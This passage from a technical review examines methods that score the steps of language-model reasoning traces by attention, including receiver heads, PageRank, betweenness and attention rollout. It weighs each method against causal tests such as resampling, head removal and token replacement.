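The last four sentences of a trace have no such readers, so they get no score. Next comes a measure of how uneven the scores of each head are. With $m$ for the number of scored sentences and $\bar v$ for their average score, the kurtosis of the head is

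$$K^{(h)} = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left(v_j^{(h)} - \bar v\right)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left(v_j^{(h)} - \bar v\right)^2\right)^2}$$

The fourth power makes a few extreme values dominate the result. Suppose a head gives some of 100 sentences the same high score and the rest the same low score. The kurtosis is about 98 if one sentence has the high score, about 8 if ten do, and 1 if fifty do.

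Bogdan and colleagues average each head's kurtosis over the 20 traces and call the heads with the highest averages receiver heads. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average of its $v_j$ over these heads. The researchers use 16 receiver heads to compare kinds of sentences, 32 for the trace about 66666, and 64 for the comparison with causal tests.

Kurtosis depends only on the relative sizes of a head's scores, so doubling all of them doesn't change it. A head can therefore qualify even if it gives distant sentences very little attention in total. When the heads are averaged, those that give more attention to distant text have more influence on the result, whatever their kurtosis.

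In the trace about 66666, the sentences with high scores tend to start a calculation or state a conclusion. Bogdan and colleagues use these sentences to divide the trace into stretches: setting up the conversion to decimal (sentences 13 to 19), carrying it out (20 to 33), finding the number of binary digits (34 to 41), noticing the conflict with the earlier answer of 20 (42 to 45), and rechecking. The outline is sensible, but several sentences open a stretch, and the researchers single out sentence 13 because of its counterfactual importance, which they measured by resampling.

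### Stability and agreement

How strongly a head concentrates its attention on a few sentences is fairly stable across problems, at least in mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues computed every head's kurtosis separately on two halves of their ten problems. The two sets of values correlated at $r = .67$, which implies a reliability of about .80 for the average over all ten.

The paper also tests whether receiver heads favour the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between two heads' sentence scores was .60. The paper interprets this as a sign that some sentences are important and that the heads identify them. But randomly selected heads correlated at .45, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Heads could also agree for reasons other than importance, such as a shared tendency to attend to certain positions or punctuation.

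The gap between .60 and .45 shrinks further once the heads are averaged. The standard formula for the reliability of an average gives .96 for 16 heads that correlate at .60 and .93 for 16 that correlate at .45, so selecting heads by kurtosis makes the combined ranking only slightly more consistent. Selection may still make the ranking more accurate, but showing this would require comparing how well receiver heads and random heads predict causal effects.

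Results from other models are mixed. Some heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B also concentrate on a few sentences, but unlike in the Qwen model, these heads are not more common in later layers. Bogdan and colleagues used 64 heads for the Llama model because this made the differences between kinds of sentences clearer. They also ran the traces through Qwen-14B, a base model without the reasoning training. The sentences with the highest scores received 1.8 times as much attention through the top 16 heads of the reasoning model as through those of the base model, which would fit the idea that reasoning training sharpens this attention. The same comparison with R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no difference, and they call the conclusion somewhat tenuous.

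### What a rank correlation of .22 is worth

Bogdan and colleagues compared the receiver-head score with two causal measures, one based on resampling and the other on attention suppression. The resampling measure is the average absolute effect of a sentence on the probabilities of distant later sentences, so raising and lowering a probability both count. Its Spearman rank correlation with the receiver-head score, calculated within each trace, averaged .22 (95% confidence interval .17 to .30) and was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. For the attention-suppression measure, the mean correlation was .19 (.10 to .28).

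The attention a sentence receives therefore carries some information about its causal effect, but not much. If the scores and effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, a rank correlation of .22 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of .23. About 18% of the sentences in the top tenth by score would also be in the top tenth by effect, compared with 10% by chance. In a trace of 144 sentences, a reader who checked the 14 with the highest scores would find two or three of the 14 most influential sentences, compared with one or two if the reader picked 14 at random.

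Finding the single most influential sentence would be harder. Under the same assumption, it would be among those 14 about a quarter of the time, and the reader would have to check the top 39 for an even chance of finding it. Using the score to choose which sentences to resample would also save few rollouts, if any. At 200 rollouts per sentence, resampling 39 scattered sentences could take 7,800. Resampling a continuous half of the trace would take about 7,300 and would also have an even chance of including the most influential sentence, if that sentence were equally likely to be anywhere.

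These figures are only illustrative, because real effects are probably far more skewed than a normal distribution, with many near zero and a few large ones. The score might do better or worse at finding those few. Noise in the resampling also lowers the measured correlation, but even if half of the variation in the measured effects were noise, the correlation with the true effects would be only about .31.

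The correlation of .22 calls for caution for two more reasons. It concerns effects on later sentences, and a sentence can change much of the text that follows without changing the answer. The correlation may also partly reflect the type of sentence, because receiver heads attend a lot to plans and little to calculations. If plans also have larger effects on later sentences, labelling each sentence as a plan or a calculation would produce some of the same correlation.

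### Self-checking sentences

Receiver heads gave the most attention to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all three again scored significantly higher than recalled facts and calculations. Plans and expressions of uncertainty also had high counterfactual importance.

Self-checks are the exception. They receive a lot of attention, but Bogdan and colleagues found that their counterfactual importance was low. This is probably in part because they tend to come in the second half of a trace, when the outcome is often nearly settled, and in part because later sentences can refer back to a check that confirmed a result without changing the course of the reasoning. For instance, the model's second conversion of 66666 to decimal gave the same value as the first.

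An analyst who treated the highest-scoring sentences as pivotal would therefore include many checks that could have gone differently without changing the answer. The scores alone do not distinguish a check that confirms a result from one that uncovers a mistake.

### Removing the heads

If receiver heads help the model to reason, removing them should harm its reasoning more than removing other heads. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 32 MATH problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, with 16 attempts at each. They removed the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis. As a control, they removed other heads instead, matching the number removed from each layer, because receiver heads are more common in late layers and those layers might matter more in general.

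| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 512 heads removed, the gap of 9.6 percentage points between the two conditions was significant ($p = .02$), and it stayed about the same after excluding attempts that ran out of space before answering. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were among the 512, so the control set had to include a few of them, which should, if anything, make the gap smaller.

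Receiver heads thus seem to matter somewhat more than others. Removing them caused a drop of 36.4 points, compared with 26.8 for the control heads, so most of the damage came from removing over a quarter of the model's heads, regardless of which ones. The result also provides little evidence about the heads used for the sentence scores, since these are the top 16 to 64 heads, all of which are among the 128 whose removal had no significant effect.

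More fundamentally, the experiment tests the heads, not the sentences they attend to. Removing a head removes everything it does, including its attention to the question and to neighbouring sentences. That attention could be essential even if the head's concentrated attention to a distant sentence had no effect. Testing the score would require blocking these heads' attention to only the high-scoring sentences, and comparing the result with blocking their attention to other sentences.

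### Attention over the next hundred tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, score single tokens instead of sentences, and select heads by the distance over which they attend. For each head they compute

$$d^{(h)} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}^{(h)} \, (t - s)$$

where $T$ is the set of tokens in the response. This is the average distance between a token and the text it attends to. They call the 30% of heads with the longest distances global and the 30% with the shortest local. A token's future attention influence is the average attention that it receives through the global heads from the tokens between 10 and 100 places later. Tokens with high values are anchors, which in their examples are often definitions, intermediate results or decisions.

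With the fixed range, almost every token can receive attention from the same number of later tokens, so early tokens gain less from their position than they do in a sum over the whole trace. But in Bogdan and colleagues' traces, which average 29 tokens per sentence, 100 tokens is about three and a half sentences. Future attention influence stops roughly where the receiver-head score begins, so it would not count the attention a plan receives when the model returns to it fifty sentences later.

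Li and colleagues report that the two ways of choosing heads support each other. When they computed future attention influence once with global heads and once with receiver heads, the peaks coincided 60.8% of the time, compared with 22.4% for randomly placed peaks. Random placement is a weak baseline, however, because even randomly selected heads overlap considerably in which sentences they attend to. A fairer comparison would use random heads.

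Li and colleagues use the local heads to find a different kind of token, which they call a preplan token. Within a familiar phrase, these heads attend almost entirely to the last few words, but at the start of a new phrase they attend to words further back. Preplan tokens are those where the average distance of the local heads' attention peaks, counting any distance over 10 tokens as 10. The model's predictions of the next word are also less certain at these points, with an average entropy of 0.36 against 0.24 at random positions.

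An anchor often comes at or just after a preplan token. This was true of 52.5% of the peaks in future attention influence, compared with 36.9% by chance. The pattern points to a weakness of any score based on attention received. In sentence 13 of the trace about 66666, "Alternatively" introduces a new method and "decimal" names it. Later text might attend mainly to "decimal", although the model may have made its choice when it wrote "Alternatively".

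### Replacing tokens and rewarding them

Unlike the receiver-head studies, Li and colleagues intervened directly on the positions their score picked out. On 70 mathematics problems, they replaced a token with one of the model's own most likely candidates for that position and let the model continue. They then measured the word overlap between the new and original continuations, as the number of content words found in both divided by the number found in either. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes to high-scoring tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-scoring ones. It was lower for the high-scoring tokens in 87% of trials.

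This is better evidence than a correlation between two observed quantities, because the experimenters changed the text. But the cause of the difference is still unclear. High-scoring tokens may occur where the model could continue in several ways, and low-scoring ones inside fixed phrases, where the model returns to the same sentence after any replacement. The score would then indicate that the model had several options, and the token's influence need not come through attention. The measure also counts changes in wording, which can be large even when the method and the answer stay the same.

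Li and colleagues then used the scores in training. The reinforcement learning method they started from gives every token of a response the same credit for the final result. They multiplied the credit by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest future attention influence. For Qwen3-8B-Base, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.4% to 42.1%. Accuracy was 39.6% when random tokens got the extra credit and 33.1% when the 40% with the lowest influence got it. A version that also passed some of the credit from anchors back to preplan tokens reached 43.2%.

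The comparison with random tokens shows that the scores contain useful information for training. But a method that selects 40% of all tokens is far from finding a pivotal step, and the combined version did worse when it selected only 20%. The training results also concern which tokens are worth reinforcing across thousands of responses, not which sentence determined the outcome of a single response. Li and colleagues say they do not treat attention maps as a complete causal account of the reasoning.

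### Attention from the final answer

Other studies count only the attention that comes from the answer. This excludes attention from later sentences that have no bearing on the outcome, such as the aside in the toy trace. It also excludes influence that passes through other steps, such as the plan's influence.

Fang and colleagues score each step by the attention it receives from the answer's last token, averaged over the heads of one layer. Informative steps scored higher. They also tested using the scores to filter out low-scoring steps before running a detector for wrong answers. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to attract false answers. Each figure is the percent chance that the detector rates a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

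| Detector | Full trace | Random steps removed | Low-attention steps removed | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained without labels | 68.63 | 63.18 | 80.51 | 87.32 |
| Probe trained with labels | 80.42 | 74.57 | 84.97 | 86.44 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 58.17 | 54.23 | 60.11 | 63.46 |
| Certainty stated by the model | 50.37 | 47.12 | 59.73 | 61.10 |

Filtering by attention helped all four detectors, while removing random steps hurt them. Fang and colleagues also train a filter on the attention scores of many traces. It does better still (last column), so the scores within a single trace are probably noisy. However, a step can help a detector recognise a wrong answer without having caused that answer.

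When a trace contains the same statement more than once, the last token of the answer tends to attend to the later version, and Fang and colleagues label the earlier one as repetitive. They found that keeping the latest of several similar steps preserved the model's internal representation of the answer better than keeping the earliest. But the earliest may still be the turning point, because the first appearance of an idea can set the course of the trace even when most of the answer's attention goes to a summary written much later.

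*FROST* treats low attention as a sign that a step is dispensable. It measures how much attention each step receives from the end of the reasoning trace and calls the steps that receive very little "reasoning outliers". Many of these are verification, self-checking or repetition. Receiver heads give self-checks some of the highest scores, so the same kind of sentence can look important or dispensable depending on whether the score counts attention from all later sentences or only from the end of the trace. Self-checks have low counterfactual importance, which is closer to the result from the end of the trace.

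The evidence for this reading of low attention is thin, since the attention plots come from single grade-school problems. To discourage outliers, the researchers behind *FROST* retrained models with a modified attention formula, which adds 1 to the denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(x_{il})}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the match between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$. The weights no longer have to sum to 1, so a head can give almost no attention to every token. After this training, the average accuracy of Phi-4-Reasoning on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 51.7%, and its average response length fell from 1,414 tokens to 450. The same training with the ordinary formula gave an average accuracy of 42.3% and an average length of 1,596 tokens.

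The new formula clearly made a difference, but the shorter traces must come from how the model adapted during training. The formula doesn't remove low-attention steps directly, because for given values of $x$, adding 1 to the denominator shrinks all of a token's weights by the same factor and leaves the order of the steps and the ratios between them unchanged. The shorter traces show that the model can learn to solve such problems with fewer steps, which is weak evidence that the low-attention steps in the original traces had no effect. *FROST* also acknowledges that its method may sometimes remove important steps that receive little attention.

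### Heads chosen with labels

*ATTNPO* also uses attention from the end of the response, but from the whole written solution, and only through heads chosen with the help of labels. For a step $s$ and a head $h$, with $F$ for the tokens of the solution, the score is

$$S_s^{(h)} = \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{m \in F} \sum_{n \in s} \alpha_{mn}^{(h)}$$

A head's quality is its step ranking accuracy, which is the share of step pairs in which the essential step has a higher score than the redundant one. The pairs include every combination of two steps from the same trace in which the three labelling models called one step essential and the other redundant.

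The toy trace illustrates this if we count the plan and the computation as essential, count the aside and the check as redundant, and assume that all steps have the same length. Attention from the answer ranks three of the four essential-redundant pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. It fails on the plan and the check because the plan scores 0.1 and the check scores 0.3. Weighted in-degree ranks all four pairs correctly.

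The best head reached 95% accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 96% in the 7B version. Few heads exceeded 90%, and most were at or below the 50% expected by chance. *ATTNPO* calls the best ones key-focus heads. Combining several improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more soon made it worse, so the method uses three. The heads also kept their roles during further training, with correlations of at least .88 between the heads' accuracies before and after.

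Most heads do no better than chance, which seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' finding that attention averaged over all the heads of a layer separated informative steps from the rest. Pooling may explain part of the conflict, because Fang and colleagues add up the attention over a step's tokens, which favours long steps, while *ATTNPO* divides by the step's length. The models, layers and labels also differ.

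The 95% accuracy is not directly comparable with the rank correlation of .22, which under the earlier normal assumption means ordering about 57% of random pairs correctly. That 57% is based on measured causal effects on hard problems, and the pairs include sentences with nearly equal effects. The 95% measures agreement with labels, using only pairs of steps that three language models could easily tell apart. Chance also slightly inflates the accuracy of the best heads, which was measured on the same traces used to pick them.

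The three language models that labeled the steps agreed only moderately before the researchers discarded the disputed ones (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.59 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers chose 300 questions that the 1.5B model answered correctly at least 87.5% of the time, because on harder questions a step that looks redundant may be exploration that the model needed. This is a reasonable way to get clean labels, but it leaves out the problems on which a single step is most likely to decide the outcome. A step counts as essential if the solution relies on it, even if the model would write it in almost every attempt.

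### Removing the top or bottom 30% of steps

*ATTNPO* tests whether the heads also work on hard problems, using traces from AIME 2024 that had led to a correct answer. The steps were scored with the single best head, and either the 30% with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest were removed. The model was then told that it had finished thinking and wrote the final solution. Removing high-scoring steps lowered the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 32 attempts, while removing low-scoring steps had little effect.

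This is a causal test of the text that uses no labels for the removed steps. It shows that the score separates groups of steps that the model needs for its final solution from groups it does not need, but not that any single step was pivotal. The final solution probably attends most to the steps that state the results it is about to report, and deleting those steps makes the results harder to report. As in Zhao and colleagues' removal experiment, the model may still have needed the low-scoring steps to write the rest of the trace.

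Comparing the result with those of simpler rules would make it more informative. Steps near the end of a trace often contain the answer, so removing the last 30% of steps might do as much damage as removing the 30% with the highest scores.

In training, the score is useful mainly for shortening responses. The training method that *ATTNPO* builds on already rewards short correct answers. Adding step scores to it cut the length of the 1.5B model's responses by another 23%, while average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 61.8%. This suggests that many low-scoring steps are unnecessary, but it doesn't show which of the remaining steps matter most.

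### Labels or kurtosis

Selecting heads by kurtosis requires no judgement about what an important step looks like. However, it favours any head with concentrated attention, so a head that attends mainly to a few line breaks or section openings would qualify as easily as one that attends to the steps of the argument. Selecting heads by labels rules out most such heads, because attention to irrelevant steps lowers their accuracy. But the scores then depend on the judgements of the labelling models, which Du and colleagues' tests suggest are a poor guide to causal importance.

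The two approaches can also favour opposite kinds of steps. Bogdan and colleagues found that receiver heads attend strongly to self-checks and to expressions of uncertainty, many of which begin with "Wait". *ATTNPO* splits traces so that steps with such openings stand alone, because they often lead to needless checking and are easier to penalise when separated. Training with the resulting scores made these openings much rarer. Yet expressions of uncertainty have high counterfactual importance on hard problems, and a step that begins with "Wait" may be the one that corrects the solution.

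Heads chosen with labels are probably better for summarising what a finished solution relies on, since the removal test supports that use. The evidence for receiver heads is weak but more relevant to finding turning points, because Bogdan and colleagues compared the heads' scores with causal effects on problems whose outcome was open. A more direct approach would be to choose heads by how well their scores predict resampling effects in one set of traces, then test them on another. None of these studies does this, although the rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues collected would be enough for a first attempt.

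## PageRank and betweenness on attention graphs

In the toy trace, in-degree ranked the aside above the check because it counted the check's attention to the aside in full, although the check itself gets little attention. One remedy is to weight attention by the importance of the reader, so that a sentence scores highly when important sentences attend to it. With $c_j$ for the score of sentence $j$ and $\lambda$ for a constant, this gives

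$$\lambda c_j = \sum_{i > j} c_i W_{ij}$$

The scores that solve this equation form an eigenvector of the weight matrix, so the measure is called eigenvector centrality. *Text Information Aggregation with Centrality Attention* (2020) uses it to score words, and notes that exactly one all-positive solution exists if every entry of the matrix is positive. A sentence attention graph doesn't meet that condition, because half of its matrix is zero. No sentence attends to the answer, so the answer scores 0. Only the answer attends to the check, so the check also scores 0, and so does each earlier sentence, back to the question.

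### A walk with restarts

PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, avoids this problem by adding restarts to a random walk. The walker moves from each sentence to an earlier one with probability equal to the attention weight between them. From the answer to "What is 15% of 80?", the walker goes to the computation half the time, and from there to the plan 70% of the time. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

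Every move in a trace leads backward, whereas links on the web lead in all directions and let the walker keep circulating. A walker who starts at the answer reaches the question after at most five moves, 2.7 on average, and then has nowhere to go. The first node would therefore receive all of the long-run score. Stacked attention layers have a similar tendency. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that under causal attention, the context of every token converges on the first token as the number of layers grows.

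With restarts, the walker follows the attention weights with probability $\alpha$, the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a random node. From the question, which attends to no earlier node, the walker always jumps. As *muxvizpy* (2026), a paper on software for biological networks, explains, the jumps make every entry of the transition matrix positive, so a unique solution exists even for a graph with such dead ends. For $n$ nodes, the score is

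$$\pi_j = \frac{1-\alpha}{n} + \alpha \sum_i \pi_i P_{ij}$$

where $P$ is the weight matrix with the question's empty row replaced by $1/n$ in every column.

The toy trace has six nodes, and we set $\alpha$ to 0.85, a common choice. The answer's score comes only from the jumps and is 0.076. The check receives the same 0.076 plus 0.85 × 0.3 times the answer's score, for a total of 0.095. The aside receives 0.076 plus 0.85 × 0.5 times the check's score, for a total of 0.116. Continuing back to the question gives the first column of scores below.

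| Step | PageRank | PageRank if attention were even | PageRank with restarts at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (plan) | .213 | .203 | .151 |
| S2 (computation) | .144 | .142 | .165 |
| S3 (aside) | .116 | .111 | .037 |
| S4 (check) | .095 | .091 | .086 |

The ranking follows the order of appearance, as it did with in-degree, so weighting the sentences that attend to each one has not moved the aside below the check. The second column assumes that every sentence divides its attention evenly among all earlier ones. Its scores are almost the same, so the attention weights matter little here. In a long trace with even attention, the tenth node would score more than five times as high as the seventy-second.

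The correction fails because PageRank weights each step's attention by that step's own score. Nothing attends to the answer, so it has the lowest score and its attention counts least. The answer gives 0.5 of its attention to the computation and the check gives 0.5 to the aside, but this adds 0.032 to the computation's score and 0.040 to the aside's.

### Restarting at the answer

Personalised PageRank lets the analyst choose where the walker lands after a jump. The last column gives the scores when every jump leads to the answer, and the aside falls to the bottom. The plan and the computation now have similar scores, and their order depends on the damping factor $\alpha$. A lower $\alpha$ favours steps that are few moves from the answer, and the plan overtakes the computation only once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.95.

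*AttnSR* (2026) uses a close variant of this score to train language-model agents. Each step is a message from the agent plus the environment's response. The final step gets a score of 1, and every earlier step gets 0.85 times the attention it receives from later steps, weighted by those steps' scores. Since this favours recent steps, the method then shifts some weight away from them. It uses the resulting weights to divide an extra reward among the steps, which is positive if the attempt went better than usual and negative if it went worse.

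With these rewards, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 97.1% of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 91.2% without them. A control that simply gave later steps larger rewards reached 92.3%, so the gain probably doesn't come from position alone. But the control also lacked a rule that shrinks the rewards when attention is diffuse, and each method had only one training run. *AttnSR* also doesn't include a comparison with the final step's direct attention, so it is unclear whether following chains of attention helped. *AttnSR* treats attention as a heuristic for relevance, not as evidence of a causal contribution.

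### Betweenness and the length of an edge

*Attribution Bias in Philosophical Knowledge Graphs* (2026) defines a node's betweenness as the share of shortest paths, across all pairs of nodes, that pass through it. This measure suits the idea of a pivotal step because a plan could connect a question to its answer even if the answer hardly attends to the plan.

Finding shortest paths requires a length for each edge, and stronger edges should be shorter. The length is commonly set to $-\log w$, where $w$ is the edge's weight. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the weights, so the shortest path is the one with the largest product. In the toy trace, the strongest route from the question to the answer is Q, S1, S2, A, which includes both the plan and the computation, as one would hope. Its product is 1.0 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while the direct edge has a weight of 0.1.

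But betweenness also counts routes between all the other pairs. The aside gets a point because the strongest route from the question to the check runs through it, and the check gets one because it connects the aside to the answer. The table gives the number of pairs whose shortest path passes through each step, under four reasonable conventions.

| Convention | S1 (plan) | S2 (computation) | S3 (aside) | S4 (check) |
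|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length $-\log w$, all edges | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Length $1-w$, all edges | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Length $-\log w$, weights below 0.25 deleted | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Every edge has length 1, weights below 0.25 deleted | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Deleting weak edges raises the aside to a tie for first place, because the plan loses its direct edge to the check and the shortest path between them now runs through the aside. If the analyst then ignores the remaining weights, the plan's score drops to zero. The question's direct edge to the computation, which has a weight of 0.3, now counts as much as any other edge, so it is shorter than the path through the plan.

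The length $1-w$ comes from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025), which uses it as a distance between tokens, though not to compute betweenness. This length gives the most sensible ranking in the toy trace, but it would fail in a long trace because nearly every step would have a betweenness of zero. A path of two edges is shorter than the direct edge only if their weights add up to more than 1 plus the direct edge's weight, which almost never happens when a sentence divides its attention among a hundred others.

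The length $-\log w$ at least has a clear meaning, since the product of 0.35 is the probability that a walker who starts at the answer takes exactly that route back to the question. The other 65% of walks take different routes, which betweenness does not count. A step on many moderately strong routes can therefore score zero, and a tiny change in one weight can move a point from one step to another.

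### TokenRank on images

The most thorough tests of PageRank on attention use image models, where most tokens are small patches of the picture. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) apply PageRank to single attention matrices and call the result TokenRank. They point out that adding up each column of the matrix, which gives each token's in-degree, is equivalent to taking one step of a walk from a random token. TokenRank continues the walk until the scores settle.

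To compare the two, they blocked attention to progressively more of the highest-ranked patches in the first half of each model's layers and measured how quickly classification accuracy fell on 5,000 images. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for four families of models. A lower value means the ranking found patches that mattered more for classification.

| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 |
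|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .79 | .80 | .88 | .89 |
| Total attention received | .27 | .49 | .47 | .71 |
| TokenRank | .26 | .46 | .44 | .64 |

TokenRank did better than column sums, the total attention each token receives, in every family, but column sums already gave most of the advantage over a random ranking. In another test, a simple classifier given only the scores, not the image, identified the object 77.5% of the time with TokenRank and 75.5% with column sums for DINOv1. The gap was similar for DINOv2 and smaller for CLIP. Replacing column sums with TokenRank also improved an image generator that uses the scores to choose which regions to refine.

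The masking test is an intervention, so it is evidence that the highest-ranked patches matter to these models. The result may not carry over to reasoning traces, where tokens can't attend to later tokens. Image patches can attend to any other patch, so the walk can circulate among patches that belong together. Erel and colleagues also give more weight to heads whose matrix has a large second eigenvalue, since this indicates clusters where the walk lingers. In a causal matrix, the eigenvalues are the weights that tokens give to themselves. The same rule would therefore favour heads in which some token after the first attends mostly to itself, which doesn't indicate a cluster of related reasoning.

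### Deciding which tokens to keep

A language model stores the key and value vectors of every token in a KV cache so that later tokens can attend to them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and one way to save memory is to delete the vectors of tokens that are least likely to matter for later text. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, rank tokens with personalised PageRank, using a damping factor of 0.85, restarts that favour recent tokens and only three moves. They then multiply each score by the length of the token's value vector, because a token with a small value vector adds little even when it receives a lot of attention.

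A preliminary test ran Llama-3.1-8B on essays and, at each of 125 positions, scored the earlier tokens using only the attention available up to that point. PageRank was better than direct attention from that position at predicting which tokens later text would attend to. Deleting the tokens with low PageRank also changed the model's next-word predictions less than choosing tokens to delete by direct attention, recency or frequency. The test did not include in-degree, the total attention a token had received from all positions up to that point, so it doesn't show that PageRank does better than in-degree.

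PageRank is not the main reason the full method works well. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, Qwen3-8B scored 47.3 with the whole cache. The table shows its scores with half or nine tenths of the tokens deleted.

| Score used for ranking | Half deleted | Nine tenths deleted |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank alone | 41.2 | 32.9 |
| Length of the value vector alone | 48.5 | 35.2 |
| Both | 48.9 | 37.6 |

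PageRank alone does worse than the value vectors, but combining the two does better than using the value vectors alone, especially when few tokens remain. Long chains of attention don't seem to help much. With half of the tokens deleted, the combined method scored 49.1 after two moves, 48.9 after three and 48.8 after ten.

Kim and Park also test a version that connects two tokens when the same recent tokens attend to both. These connections run in both directions, so the walk no longer collects at the first token. But on a graph with symmetric weights, a walk without restarts spends time at each node in proportion to the total weight of its edges. Here that total equals the attention the token receives from the recent tokens, so without restarts this version of PageRank would again reduce to in-degree.

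This second version did well on reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 52.4% of the problems in MATH-500 whether the cache had room for 4,096 tokens or 512. With the smaller cache, the first version solved 47.4% and the best competing method 46.0%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with the cache at an eighth of the maximum length, the two versions solved seven and six. A method that deletes tokens based on their current attention solved eleven, more than the nine the model solved with a full-sized cache, so differences of this size could easily be noise.

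These results show that a few hundred well-chosen tokens can be enough to continue a solution. They don't identify the steps that determined the solution, because a sentence that changed the method may be safe to delete once the model has acted on it, as in the experiments that removed whole steps. Kim and Park also rank single tokens, and the tokens they keep may come from dozens of sentences.

### The missing test on sentences

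No study seems to have compared the PageRank, eigenvector centrality or betweenness of sentences in a reasoning trace with the sentences' causal effects. The closest is *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025), which applies PageRank to a different kind of graph. Each node is a type of token at one layer, such as the full stop at layer 25, and the edges come from estimates of how much each internal feature contributes to a prediction.

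They silenced highly ranked nodes one at a time and checked whether the meaning of the model's output changed. In Qwen3-0.6B, silencing a top-ten node changed it in 58% of cases on average, compared with 38% for the next ten. In Llama-8B, the ranking made little difference, with 28% for the top ten and 25% for the next ten. The node with the largest effect in Qwen3-0.6B was the space character at layer 27, which changed 97% of outputs. A model that can no longer process spaces will fail on any problem, so this result doesn't help identify the pivotal sentence.

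Bogdan and colleagues have both the attention weights and the resampling effects for the sentences in their 20 traces, but they score sentences only by the attention received. Anyone with these data could test PageRank directly by computing it on the same heads and checking whether its correlation with the effects exceeds .22. The comparison should also include a ranking by order of appearance, because PageRank may largely reproduce that order.

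## Rollout, maximum flow and answer-directed flow

PageRank gives a long chain of attention less weight than a short one, because its damping factor reduces the walker's chance of continuing at every move. Flow methods have no damping factor. They trace attention back from the answer, hop by hop, to the question or the input tokens, and score each step by how much flow passes through it or ends at it.

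### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced rollout and attention flow, the two methods that later work builds on. In a model's upper layers, the vector at each position mixes information from many positions, so a high attention weight on the seventh position need not mean that the model is using the seventh word. Both methods therefore trace the weights down through the lower layers to the input.

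Tracing them requires a correction for the residual stream, since each layer adds its output to the vector that was already there. With $V$ for the vectors that enter a layer, $W$ for the attention matrix averaged over heads, and $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, Abnar and Zuidema write the output as $V + WV = (W + I)V$. They then rescale the matrix so that its rows sum to 1 again:

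$$A = 0.5W + 0.5I$$

This assumes, by convention rather than measurement, that each token keeps exactly half of its old content at every layer and takes the other half from attention.

Rollout multiplies the corrected matrices of successive layers. With $A_l$ for the matrix of layer $l$, the rollout up to that layer is

$$\tilde{A}_l = A_l \tilde{A}_{l-1}$$

Each entry sums the strengths of all paths from a position in layer $l$ to an input token, where a path's strength is the product of its weights.

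Suppose a model has two layers, both with the attention weights of the toy trace, and the question attends only to itself. After one layer, the answer's rollout assigns 0.05 to the plan, half of the answer's direct attention to it. After two layers, it assigns 0.153 to the plan, mostly from the path through the computation. It assigns 0.265 to the computation, 0.150 to the check and 0.038 to the aside.

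Every path eventually leads back to the question, so adding layers doesn't keep improving the ranking. With 48 such layers, less than a billionth of the answer's rollout would remain outside the question. Real sentences also attend to themselves, which slows this concentration. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without causal attention, and they warn that under causal attention both methods favour the first tokens unless the analyst corrects for how many tokens each position can attend to.

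### The original tests

To test the two methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer model to read the start of a sentence and predict whether the verb that follows is singular or plural. For example, after "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores over 2,000 sentences.

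| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .69 | .32 | .32 |
| 3 | −.11 | .51 | .70 |
| 6 | .29 | .71 | .70 |

Raw attention predicts the effects well only in the first layer, while rollout and attention flow improve in deeper layers. Their correlations are far higher than the .22 for receiver heads, but the task is much easier, since each sentence is short and the answer usually depends on a single noun.

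The advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model. Abnar and Zuidema used a version of DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They compared the scores with gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each word would affect the output. In the last layer, the correlation was .09 for raw attention, .13 for rollout and .14 for attention flow, compared with .46, .54 and .61 in the small model.

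### Paths through layers and paths through text

In rollout, each node of the graph is one position at one layer. Edges connect it to the positions it attends to in the layer below, so every path runs through a single pass of the model. A sentence attention graph pools attention across layers, and its paths run from later sentences to earlier ones.

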